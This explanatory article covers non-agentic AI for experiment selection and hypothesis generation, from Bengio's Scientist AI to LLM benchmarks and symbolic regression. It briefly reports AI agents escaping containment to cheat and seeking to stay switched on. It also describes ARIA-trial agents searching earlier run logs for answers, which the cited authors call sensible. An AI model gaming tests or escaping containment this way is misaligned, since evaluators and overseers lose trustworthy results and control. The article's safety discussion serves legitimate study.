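# Choosing experiments and proposing hypotheses with AI that has no goals of its own

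## The research loop and the decisions in it

Non-agentic AI is AI that answers questions about the world and pursues no goals in it. In a laboratory, such a system would estimate how probable each explanation of the data is and the likely result of a proposed experiment. It would not order reagents, operate instruments or favour one result over another. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern machine learning, argues that such a system could bring science many of the benefits people expect from AI agents (programs that plan and act to reach a goal) with much less danger that humans lose control of it. But somebody also has to choose the question, choose and carry out the test, and judge when the evidence is good enough, and it is not obvious how much of that work a system without goals can take over.

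### The loop

Experimental science runs in a loop. Researchers start from data, form several explanations that could each account for the data, run an experiment for which those explanations predict different results, add the outcome to the data, and repeat.

Suppose a chemical plant's catalyst, the solid that speeds up its main reaction, loses activity after a few weeks. An impurity in the feedstock may be sticking to the metal and poisoning it, or heat may be making the tiny metal particles clump together, which leaves less surface for the reaction. Both explanations fit what the engineers have seen. A chemist can start to tell them apart by running the catalyst on purified feedstock, since the activity should hold up if the impurity is to blame but should probably keep falling if clumping is.

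AI systems already take part in this loop but seldom complete it. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a review not yet peer reviewed, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) note that laboratories have confirmed findings from several such systems, but they call the full passage from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". They attribute this partly to the cost of checking. In mathematics, a computer can often verify a candidate solution at almost no cost, so a program can generate many candidates and keep the few that work. A biological test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question, so the choice of tests matters a great deal when a group can afford only twenty.

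### Learning from a result

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic of learning from an experiment. Each hypothesis H begins with a prior, the probability it had before the result D came in. The rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of that result if the hypothesis is true:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

The divisor P(D) is the sum of the products for all the hypotheses, so the new probabilities add up to one. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data.

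Suppose the chemist starts by giving each of the two explanations a probability of 0.5. If the impurity is the cause, the activity should hold steady on purified feedstock with probability 0.9. If clumping is the cause, the probability is 0.3, because clumping may not show in a short run. The chemist runs the test and the activity holds steady. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the impurity and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for clumping. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.60, gives updated probabilities of 0.75 for the impurity and 0.25 for clumping, which become the priors for the next experiment.

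Entropy measures how much uncertainty remains, in bits. It is the sum, over all possibilities, of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. Each side of a fair coin has probability 0.5, and the logarithm of 0.5 is −1, so the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads three times in four is easier to guess and has about 0.81 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

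The chemist's two hypotheses were equally likely before the test, and the result made one more likely than the other. Uncertainty fell from 1 bit to 0.81, so the run removed about 0.19 bits. Had the activity dropped instead, the posterior would have been 0.125 for the impurity and 0.875 for clumping, with an entropy of 0.54 bits, and the run would have removed 0.46 bits. The information gained from an experiment thus depends on its result, which nobody knows beforehand. Designers of experiments therefore average the gain over the possible results and call this the expected information gain.

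### Eight decisions

The chemist got a posterior from Bayes' rule only after people had settled eight questions that the rule leaves open.

| Decision | In the catalyst example |
|---|---|
| The question | Why does this catalyst lose activity? |
| The space of hypotheses | The impurity or clumping, and nothing else |
| The measure of a good experiment | Bits of uncertainty removed, perhaps per day or per dollar |
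| The allowed experiments | Anything that fits the small test reactor and involves no toxic gas |
| The next experiment | A run on purified feedstock |
| The go-ahead | The head of the laboratory approves the cost and the risk |
| The running | A technician loads the reactor and logs the activity |
| The reading of results, and the decision to stop | A loss under 5% counts as "steady"; work ends once one hypothesis passes 0.95 |

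A laboratory usually settles the question, the hypotheses, the measure and the allowed experiments near the start of a project, and makes the other four decisions each time it goes round the loop. Mistakes in the early choices do a lot of damage that is easy to miss. If the real cause is a film of carbon on the metal, and nobody has listed it, the probabilities of the impurity and of clumping will still add up to one, and the laboratory will wrongly blame one of them. The measure matters just as much, because a chemist who wants to understand the failure will choose different runs from one who only wants the catalyst to last until the next shutdown.

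Approving an experiment and running it are separate steps, even when one person does both. A person can approve an experiment that a robot performs, and a technician can carry out by hand an experiment that a program chose and no one reviewed.

Researchers already divide the decisions between people and software in different ways. Zitnik and colleagues favour having scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI keeps comparing the hypotheses with incoming results and records which hypothesis led to each result. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) leaves more of the decisions to software. A language model writes the candidate hypotheses, and the software then concentrates experiments where disagreement is greatest. The paper criticises earlier automated laboratories for relying on people to formulate the hypotheses, and for typically using a measure that favoured experiments that sharpened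 the software's predictions over experiments that would decide between competing mechanisms.

### Predictor and selector

A predictor is a model that gives probabilities for hypotheses and experimental outcomes but makes no choices. A selector is the person or program that uses those probabilities to pick an experiment.

In the catalyst example, the purified run has left a probability of 0.75 that the impurity is the cause, and two further tests are possible. The chemist could cut open a used pellet and look at it under an electron microscope, where enlarged particles should appear with probability 0.9 if clumping is the cause and 0.1 if the impurity is. Or the chemist could run a fresh pellet at a lower temperature, where the activity should hold with probability 0.8 if clumping is the cause and 0.3 if the impurity is. The four probabilities for these tests come from the predictor.

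In one case, a chemist reads the predictor's four probabilities on a screen. The microscope would separate the explanations better, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 compared with 0.8 and 0.3 for the cooler run, but it would use up the only old pellet in the building. The chemist picks the cooler run and keeps the pellet for later. In another case, a program receives the same probabilities. Its rule is to choose the test with the widest gap between its two probabilities, so it books the microscope and sends the pellet off. When the image comes back, the program passes the result to the predictor, collects new probabilities and orders the next test.

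The predictor did the same thing on both days, but the selector changed, which affected who would have noticed that there was only one pellet.

### The Scientist AI proposal

The best-known plan for a predictor without goals grew out of a worry about how companies train AI agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system trained to maximise reward is likely to acquire instrumental goals, which are goals that help with almost any other goal, such as staying switched on. Bengio returned to the point in September 2026 in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, after a run of incidents in which AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks. He offers a set of hypotheses about the causes, and describes staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it as stepping stones toward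 other aims. Experiments are also meant to teach us about the world, which is one reason to take some care in letting a machine choose them.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability of that answer. Both are meant to follow Bayes' rule, with a prior that favours short theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

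The inference machine averages the theories' predictions, weighting each theory by its posterior probability. With the impurity theory at 0.75 and the clumping theory at 0.25, the probability that the microscope shows enlarged particles is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. A system that adopted only the leading theory would answer 0.10. The authors consider the averaging useful for safety as well as science, because a plausible theory that predicts harm from an action raises the estimated risk even when another theory fits the data equally well. Nobody can list and average all possible theories, so in practice a neural network has to approximate the result. The authors concede that researchers have tried the relevant methods only on fairly small theories within single fields and have yet to show how they scale.

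Scientist AI is designed not to be an agent. Bengio and colleagues break agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for one state of the world over another, all else being equal). Each comes in degrees. A chess program is goal-directed because it plays to win. A classifier that learns only to fit the probabilities in its data is not, but they say it becomes so if its designers give one class twice the weight of another. They claim that a system needs all three properties to pose a risk of loss of control. Scientist AI is intelligent, but it is supposed to have no goals and can only output probabilities. The selector in the catalyst laboratory is harder to classify by this test, because it ranks experiments by a score that somebody chose for it.

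The 2025 research plan follows the loop closely. The Scientist AI holds a probability distribution over theories. A separate neural network, an experiment generator trained to favour informative experiments, proposes ones likely to tell those theories apart, and humans perform or simulate them. The plan also calls for a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each proposed experiment and blocks any that exceed a threshold. So even in the original proposal, software has a large share in choosing the next experiment, though people still run it and can refuse to.

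LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded in June 2025 to build the system, published a more formal version in July 2026. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) train a Predictor on a fixed set of statements, each marked as a direct observation or as somebody's claim. An article asserting that sulphur poisons the catalyst would enter the data as the fact that its author asserted this, and whether sulphur does poison it would remain a hypothesis with a probability attached. The distinction matters in practice because the system learns from the scientific literature, which contains errors. A second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that bear on a question, much as a proof sketch bears on a conjecture, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to those too. The training is consequence-invariant, meaning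 that the real-world effects of the model's answers never influence how its developers update it. Whether this is enough to keep the model from developing goals is disputed.

In announcing the paper, LawZero (2026) describes "separate, auditable code" that would handle actions such as searches and tool use. The paper calls this code the Scaffold and requires that every choice it makes follow explicit criteria that people can audit. The catalyst laboratory's ordering program would fit that description fairly well, since an inspector could read its rule about the widest gap in a line or two. An inspector could not do this with a neural network trained end to end to run the laboratory.

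The authors hope to speed up research, especially in health care, without creating systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. LawZero expects to offer scientists hypothesis generation and probabilistic reasoning in fields from medicine to climate change. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first serve as a guardrail on other companies' AI. For now, evidence on how predictors and selectors behave in laboratories has to come from other systems.

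Bengio and colleagues also limit the safety argument to goals that might arise inside the Predictor. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that someone builds on top of the Predictor, for which they list a safety case as future work. Such an agent would not be hard to build. The 2025 paper describes repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, having outside software carry out the answers, and feeding in what happens. A laboratory that connects a predictor to an ordering program and a robot, and returns every result to the predictor, has built something close to that, but with a short list of permitted actions and a score in place of an open-ended goal. Which of the eight decisions can a laboratory hand to software without building an agent?

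## Proposing hypotheses

A missing hypothesis, like the carbon film in the catalyst example, can mislead the chemist at every later step, so it matters how a program draws up the list. Listing hypotheses still looks like the safest of the eight decisions to hand to software, because a list does nothing by itself and a chemist can cross out silly entries and add others. A program can draw up the list by sampling from an approximate posterior, searching a database for rules, or generating text with a language model.

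### Sampling from a posterior

Suppose the catalyst's problem can have more than one cause at a time. With two possible causes, there are three hypotheses, since either cause could be acting alone or both could be acting together. The score of each hypothesis is its prior times its likelihood.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity alone | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
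| Clumping alone | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Both together | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

The scores add up to 0.12, and dividing each score by that sum gives the posterior. With 60 suspects there are more than a billion billion combinations, too many to add up in practice, although any single score is still easy to compute.

A GFlowNet (short for generative flow network) is a neural network that builds a hypothesis one piece at a time. It is trained to produce each finished hypothesis with a frequency proportional to its score, without first adding up the scores of all possible hypotheses. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal introduced the method in 2021.

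The name comes from a picture of water running through pipes. In the catalyst example, 0.12 units of water enter at the top, and each finished hypothesis drains off an amount equal to its score. At the first junction, 0.08 units flow towards "impurity" and 0.04 towards "clumping", so the network starts with the impurity with probability 2/3. After the impurity, 0.06 units drain off and 0.02 flow on towards adding clumping, so the network stops there with probability 3/4. After clumping, 0.02 units drain off and 0.02 flow on towards adding the impurity, so it stops with probability 1/2. The probability is therefore 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 for the impurity alone and 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 for clumping alone. Two routes lead to both together, with a total probability of 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. These are the posteriors in the table.

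The flows are unknown when training begins, so the network estimates them. The training program compares the estimated flow into each junction with the flow out of it and adjusts the network to shrink the gap. If every gap were zero, the network would sample each hypothesis exactly in proportion to its posterior, without anyone having to add up all the scores. In practice, training only makes the gaps small, so the sampling is approximate.

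A program that kept only the best hypothesis would return "impurity alone", which in this example would be wrong half the time. It would also hide the 0.17 + 0.33 = 0.5 probability that clumping plays some part. A plant manager who bought a purification unit on that advice might find the catalyst still losing activity. Sampling many hypotheses retains such possibilities, and where the samples differ suggests what to test next. Unlikely hypotheses take more samples to find. One with a posterior of 0.05 has a 64% chance of turning up at least once in 20 draws, and it takes about 60 draws to raise that to 95%.

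The network can only build hypotheses from the pieces it is given, so if "carbon film" is not among them, no hypothesis will contain it. It can also miss good hypotheses that the pieces do allow, because it learns from the combinations it tries during training. If it never tries any near a good one, the samples give no sign that anything is missing. The ranking is only as good as the prior and the likelihood, both of which somebody had to specify.

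### Searching a database for rules

Inductive logic programming starts from a database of facts and looks for general rules that explain a set of examples. Suppose a company has records of twelve catalysts, six that failed early and six that lasted. The records list each catalyst's metal, supplier, feedstock contents and operating temperature.

The search often begins with the most general rule, that every catalyst fails early, and adds one condition at a time. A simple score is the number of failures the rule covers, minus the number of survivors it wrongly covers, minus one point for each condition. "Nickel catalysts fail early" covers five failures and three survivors, so it scores 5 − 3 − 1 = 1. Adding "when the feedstock contains sulphur" leaves four failures and no survivors, so the score rises to 4 − 0 − 2 = 2. Adding "in the old reactor" leaves three failures, so the score falls to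 3 − 0 − 3 = 0. The program keeps the rule about nickel and sulphur, sets aside the four failures it covers, and searches again for a rule that covers the remaining two.

Anyone can check such a rule against the records. A rule can also link facts from several tables, for example that a catalyst fails if its support contains an oxide, that oxide reacts with water, and the feedstock is wet. The yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden uses such searches to help propose its hypotheses.

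A rule can only mention conditions that somebody recorded in the database. The ranking rewards fit and brevity, a rough stand-in for probability, and can easily mislead when the data are few. With 100 possible conditions, there are 161,700 ways to combine three of them. If each condition were true or false of each catalyst at random, with even odds, about 215 of those combinations would still cover at least four of the six failures and none of the survivors. So a rule that fits twelve catalysts perfectly has little support until it correctly predicts what happens to a thirteenth.

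### Generating hypotheses with a language model

A researcher describes the problem to a large language model, pastes in data or papers, and asks for explanations. The researcher can repeat the request many times, remove duplicates, and rank the remaining explanations by asking the model again or by running tests.

A language model doesn't need the building blocks or database columns to be fixed beforehand, so it could suggest a carbon film to a chemist who had never thought of one. But nobody can list what it would never suggest, because that depends on the training text, the prompt and whatever else the model reads during the session. Ranking the suggestions is also difficult. The probability that a language model assigns to a sentence measures how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true, so a familiar false explanation can easily rank above an unfamiliar true one.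 Developers therefore have to add another way of ranking.

#### BoxingGym

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) has ten simulated environments based on statistical models from real science, such as models of dugong growth, the spread of a disease, and predator and prey populations. A language model picks an experiment (say, the age at which to measure a dugong), receives a simulated result, and repeats this up to ten times. It then predicts new results. An error of 0 is about as good as always guessing the overall average, and a negative error is better.

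GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, improved a good deal with more data in some environments and got worse in others. Its error on a population of peregrine falcons fell from 1.95 before any experiments to −0.57 after ten. On people's choices between a small reward now and a larger one later, its error rose from 0.32 to 0.87, which the paper attributes to overfitting, or reading too much into a few observations.

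The study also gave each model the same problems stripped of their scientific context, so that a question about rewards became one about "a tuple of three values". It reports that models often did better without the context, partly because a model given the context would start from a strong assumption and never revise it. In the signal-finding environment, for example, a model assumed that signals faded evenly around the origin. GPT-4o's scores support the finding that models often did better only weakly. Removing the context helped GPT-4o in three of the eight tasks that allow a comparison, and most of the differences were no bigger than the noise between runs.

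Gandhi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a tool for writing and fitting its own statistical models. The tool did not help reliably, since GPT-4o tended to pick formulas that were too simple, such as straight lines for curved relationships. The researchers then had GPT-4o explain its findings to a second copy that had seen no experiments. On moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, the first copy had an error of 0.36 and the second had an error of 0.68.

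These scores no longer reflect what language models can do. The failures are still useful to know about, especially the way a first assumption can persist through ten experiments, because a person reading a single fluent hypothesis would have no way to spot this.

#### AutoDiscovery

In BoxingGym, people supplied the question, but *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives only a dataset and chooses what to ask. It proposes a hypothesis, writes a program to test it on the data, reads the output and goes on to another, up to 500 hypotheses.

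The system ranks hypotheses by how far the evidence shifts the model's answers. The program prompts GPT-4o several times to judge whether a hypothesis is true, first before the test and then again with the results in the prompt. If the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the test, the method adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false", so the estimate starts at 9/12 = 0.75. If the model then answers "true" only once out of 10 after the test, pooling all the answers gives 10/22 = 0.45. The result counts as a surprise because the estimate has crossed 0.5. With three "true" answers afterwards, the estimate would be 12/22 = 0.55 and the result would not count, even though the model now answers "false" seven times in ten.

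A tree search uses these surprises to choose where to look next. Each hypothesis can have follow-up hypotheses branching from it, and the program gives priority to branches that have produced many surprises or that it has seldom visited. For example, if one branch has produced 8 surprises in 20 visits and another has produced 1 in 4, the paper's formula, with the weight on exploration set to 1, gives the first a score of 0.40 + 0.56 = 0.96 and the second a score of 0.25 + 1.26 = 1.51, so the program visits the second.

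Over 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, the system found 5% to 29% more surprises than the other search strategies with the same budget. People with master's degrees or doctorates in science and engineering also rated the hypotheses. About 67% of the hypotheses found by belief shift surprised the raters, compared with 11% to 21% when the search followed the model's direct ratings of how surprising, interesting or useful a hypothesis was. However, the raters found the hypotheses about equally interesting and useful whichever score had guided the search.

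A surprise of this kind may not be a discovery. If GPT-4o is mistaken about something that every sociologist knows, correcting it counts as a surprise. Running 500 tests on one dataset can also produce positive results by chance. If all 500 hypotheses were false and the program used the customary 5% significance threshold, about 25 would still pass. People checked 175 of the system's experiments on one dataset and found that about 98% were valid and faithfully carried out, but a valid analysis can still produce a false positive.

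#### The ARIA trial

Newer models have done better on a harder kind of problem. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a trial at ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. The trial tested whether a language model could find rules it could not have read about. The researchers invented five virtual worlds (chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference), each with about five laws that do not hold on Earth.

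Their software, Albert, splits the work among several copies of a model. An Explorer takes some first measurements. A Theorist writes several competing hypotheses, each with an experiment to test it, and a Director chooses which to pursue and when to stop. A Technician then runs the chosen experiment on simulated instruments without changing the plan. When the record gets too long, a Chronicler condenses it. Because the roles are separate, a reader of the logs can often tell whether the Theorist never proposed the right law or the Director never picked it. Albert has no predictor in the sense used here, because no role is assigned to supply probabilities to a separate selector.

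GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five laws in ecology, physics or genetics. Rowstron and Chadha plot scores for models going back to Gemini 2.5 Pro and see a large improvement over the preceding six months.

The scoring is generous, as the paper partly acknowledges. Each model ran three times in each world and only its best run counted, so a model that solved a world in 40% of its attempts would get full marks 78% of the time. Wrong laws carried no penalty, so a model that found three laws and made up two others would score the same as one that found only the three, though a laboratory would much prefer the second model.

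In the trial's first runs, agents could see the logs of earlier attempts, and some searched them for answers. Rowstron and Chadha regard this as sensible behaviour in a poorly isolated test, and they now isolate each run. An agent that found a theory in the logs could have submitted the same one as an agent that worked it out, and only a record of what each had opened would distinguish them.

In a separate test, Albert had to find a good alloy by mixing 40 compounds, with a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. Letting the model write code or carry over lessons from earlier runs did not automatically help much. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. That would be a large difference in a laboratory where each experiment costs money.

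### The enzyme claim

Outside a simulation, nobody can isolate an AI from outside influence, and a dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows how much that matters. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its Claude model had found a new molecular system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, was also first noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA.

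According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a row of repeats beside a reverse transcriptase gene in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the system ART. In the preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the repeats. They trace this recognition to signals inside Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, that respond to repeated DNA.

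Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described the same thing. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. Over three years he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

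In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre offers two possible explanations but does not claim to know what happened. His material may have reached the model through training, or people may have brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the word "autonomous" suggests. He thinks the second is more plausible. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists. The prompt already gave the agents a large part of a hypothesis by telling them which family of enzymes to look at.

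The discovery itself is weak evidence about whether the agents found the repeats from the DNA alone or their model had learned about them from Mestre's drafts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agents would have flagged the repeats with probability 0.6 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. Someone who began at even odds should then raise the probability of a leak only from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.57. The transcripts are better evidence because they can rule out an agent opening a file about the repeats during the session, but they cannot show what the model learned in training. The internal signals suggest that a general ability to notice repeats could have been enough, though a model that had also read about these repeats would presumably have the same ability.

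A more informative experiment would be to plant an artificial anomaly in the database that no biologist has described and see whether the agents flag it. Success would show that they could have found ART unaided, though not that they did. Anthropic could also rerun the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded anything. If the older model found ART, a leak would not be needed to explain the discovery. A failure would be weaker evidence, since older models are also less capable.

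The same argument arose again in November, when Anthropic reported that Claude had helped show that some bacterial and viral proteins assemble into vaults, hollow particles that biologists knew from animal and plant cells. According to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), Mestre had been using Claude to write a program that modelled how similar proteins assemble, and he found the coincidence suspicious. Anthropic again denied any influence. This time the idea was already partly public, because biologists had found similar sequences in simple organisms. Edward Marcotte, an evolutionary biochemist, considered the laboratory confirmation the more important result. Seven of the 44 genes that Claude helped choose produced vault-like structures.

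### Checking a proposed hypothesis

Before spending money on a machine's hypothesis, a user can search for earlier work on the whole idea and on each of its parts. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains, earlier studies had already identified the enzyme in ART, and Anthropic's claim of novelty rested on the row of repeats and an extra protein of unknown function. Finding nothing doesn't prove the hypothesis is new, and no search would have turned up Mestre's drafts. The user should therefore keep a record of everything the model could read, including attached files and old logs, and run the request again without the documents closest to the answer. If the hypothesis reliably disappears when one of them is removed, that document probably supplied it.

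The next step is to ask for a prediction that could fail and to write it down before anyone runs the test. A successful prediction supports a hypothesis more strongly when the result would be unlikely if the hypothesis were false. Suppose a hypothesis starts at a probability of 0.5 and gives a result a probability of 0.9. If the result would have a probability of 0.85 even if the hypothesis were false, seeing it raises the probability of the hypothesis only to about 0.51. If the result would have a probability of 0.1 instead, seeing it raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.9. Language models often offer predictions that provide little support, such as "the activity will decline over time", which almost any explanation of a failing catalyst would also predict.

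It also helps to ask the AI for a rival hypothesis that fits the same data, and for an experiment for which the two predict different results. Anthropic's early experiments suggest that ART may be programmable, as CRISPR is, but nobody yet knows what the system does. If the repeats act as guides, changing one repeat's sequence should send the enzyme to a different target. If they do some other job for the virus, such as helping it copy its DNA, the change should not redirect the enzyme.

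## Finding equations that people can read

An equation is an unusually easy hypothesis to test, because anyone with a calculator can compare its predictions with measurements. Symbolic regression is a computer search for equations. Ordinary regression adjusts the constants in a formula that somebody has chosen until it fits the data, while symbolic regression also searches for the formula, weighing how closely each candidate fits against how long it is.

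### A short formula and a longer one

Suppose the chemist measures how fast the catalyst works at five concentrations of the reactant, C. Each measured rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Concentration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2.1 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 9.7 |

Here are four formulas that a search might find. Length is the total number of constants, variables and arithmetic operations in a formula, counting repeats. Error is the sum of the squared differences between the formula's predictions and the measurements.

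| Formula | Length | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 1 | 35.86 |
| 1.95 × C | 3 | 0.1871 |
| C / (0.480 + 0.0078 × C) | 7 | 0.1335 |
| A polynomial in C with five constants | 17 | 0 |

The polynomial passes through every point, so it fits the random errors along with the chemistry. It gives a rate of 17.1 at a concentration of 6, where the trend suggests about 11.5, and a rate of 5.2 with no reactant.

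The two formulas in the middle are both sensible. In the shorter one, doubling the reactant doubles the rate. In the longer one, the rate levels off, as it would if the reaction sites on the catalyst's surface were filling up. Between concentrations of 1 and 5, their predictions differ by at most 0.14, which is less than the measurement error.

### Evolving formulas

PySR, an open-source program that Miles Cranmer published in 2023, finds formulas by a kind of artificial evolution. It stores each formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and constants and variables at the tips. It begins with a population of small random formulas. At each step it draws a handful of them, copies the best one and makes a random change, or mutation, to the copy. A mutation might replace a plus sign with a multiplication sign, add or delete a branch, or adjust a constant. Sometimes the program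 exchanges branches between two formulas instead. The new formula then replaces an old one.

Suppose the population contains C / 0.5, which equals 2 × C. A mutation adds a branch to give C / (0.5 + 0.1 × C). This has the right structure for a rate that levels off, but its error is 39.3, worse than the constant 5.9, because the 0.1 is far too big. PySR also runs a numerical optimiser that adjusts the constants without changing the structure. Here it would change them to 0.480 and 0.0078, reducing the error to 0.13. Without that step, evolution would throw away many good structures because they first appeared with bad constants.

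The program keeps the best formula it finds at each length, which gives the user a curve of error against complexity. In the example, adding two pieces to get a straight line reduces the error from 35.86 to 0.19, and adding four more reduces it only to 0.13. PySR scores each step by the drop in the natural logarithm of the error per added piece, which is 2.63 for the line and 0.08 for the longer formula. A user would normally pick the line, where the curve bends. With five measurements that each have an error of 0.2, even the true formula should leave a total squared error of about 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, so the line already fits as well as anyone could expect.

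The line may still be wrong, and collecting more data from the same range would be a slow way to find out. At a concentration of 3, the two formulas differ by 0.10, and the chemist would need about 17 repeats before that gap was twice the uncertainty of the average. At a concentration of 20, the line gives 39.1 and the longer formula gives 31.4. That gap is 38 times the measurement error, so a single run would be enough to tell them apart.

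The line's prediction at 20 is uncertain by only about 0.5. The longer formula's prediction is much less certain, because the five points barely determine its second constant, and a value near zero would make it almost the same as the line. A measured rate of 36 would therefore rule out the line, but the longer formula could still fit with a new constant. A rate of 39 would favour the line but couldn't exclude a slight levelling off.

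### Libraries, posteriors and language models

SINDy, which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published in 2016, selects terms from a list instead of evolving equations. The user supplies the possible terms, such as C, C² and √C, and the program fits a coefficient for every term at once. It deletes the terms with small coefficients, refits the rest, and repeats until there are no more terms to delete. Researchers mostly use it on recordings of systems that change over time, to find differential equations that describe them.

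With only C and C² in the library, the catalyst data give 2.08 × C − 0.030 × C². Deleting terms with coefficients smaller than 0.1 in absolute value removes the second term and restores the straight line. With a cut-off of 0.01, the second term stays, and the formula gives a negative rate at any concentration above 69. The arithmetic is simple and fast, but a basic library cannot contain the formula that levels off, because that formula has unknown constants in its denominator and is not a sum of listed terms.

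The Bayesian machine scientist, which Roger Guimerà, Marta Sales-Pardo and colleagues introduced in 2020, assigns each formula a probability. Its prior comes from how often operations occur in formulas on Wikipedia. Like a GFlowNet, it aims to sample formulas in proportion to their posterior probability, which it does by moving from one formula to another through random changes.

It scores formulas with the Bayesian information criterion. When the noise is known, this is the squared error divided by the noise variance, plus a penalty of the logarithm of the number of measurements for each fitted constant. Lower is better. The line scores 4.68 + 1.61 = 6.29 and the longer formula 3.34 + 3.22 = 6.56. A formula's weight is e raised to minus half its score, so with equal priors the line has a posterior of 0.53 and the longer formula 0.47. If the prior also halves for every extra piece, the longer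 formula's four additional pieces cut its posterior to 0.05. This drop comes entirely from the prior, and it would give a selector much less reason to choose the run at 20.

Averaging can also hide the disagreement. A predictor that weighted the two formulas 0.53 and 0.47 would give a rate of 35.5 at a concentration of 20, which neither formula predicts, so a selector needs each formula's prediction separately.

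Language models can also propose formulas. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes each candidate as a short Python function and leaves the constants blank for a numerical optimiser to fill in. Unlike the other methods, this one can use the variables' names, so the model can guess an exponential from a column headed "temperature" before anyone has looked at the numbers. In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) uses the language model only to propose formulas, at the start and whenever the existing ones fit badly. Ordinary numerical code fits the constants, weighs the formulas and picks the next experiment.

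### Tests that memory cannot pass

The same ability makes language models hard to test. Many benchmarks use equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and *A-SR* (2026) points out that a model has probably met those equations in training and may recognise one from its variable names or units. This makes it hard to interpret *SymbolicLM* (2026), which reports that a specially trained model finds the correct form of 58% of the Feynman equations. *LLM-ACES* (2026) reports exact recovery of 31 of 120 Feynman equations and 17 of 63 textbook dynamical systems, and treats its own result as a sign of recall from training.

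LLM-SRBench, a set of 239 problems, guards against this. According to *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), it includes known physical models rewritten in unfamiliar forms, along with synthetic problems. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied 129 of the synthetic problems, which combine an established mechanism with an invented term. It compared published scores with those of its own very simple method, a relative of SINDy that picks from a fixed list of 10 to 60 terms and is given no information about what the variables mean.

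| Method | Accurate to 1% | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29% | 4.7% |
| LLM-SR, a language-model search from 2025 | 41% | 5.4% |
| SR-Scientist, a language-model agent | 64% | 7.8% |
| Fixed list of terms | 78% | 19.8% |

The middle column counts tasks on which more than 95% of predictions were within 1% of the truth. Most formulas that met this standard were still wrong. The fixed list predicted accurately on 78% of the tasks, but only 40% of its formulas stayed very close to the truth both inside and outside the range of the training data.

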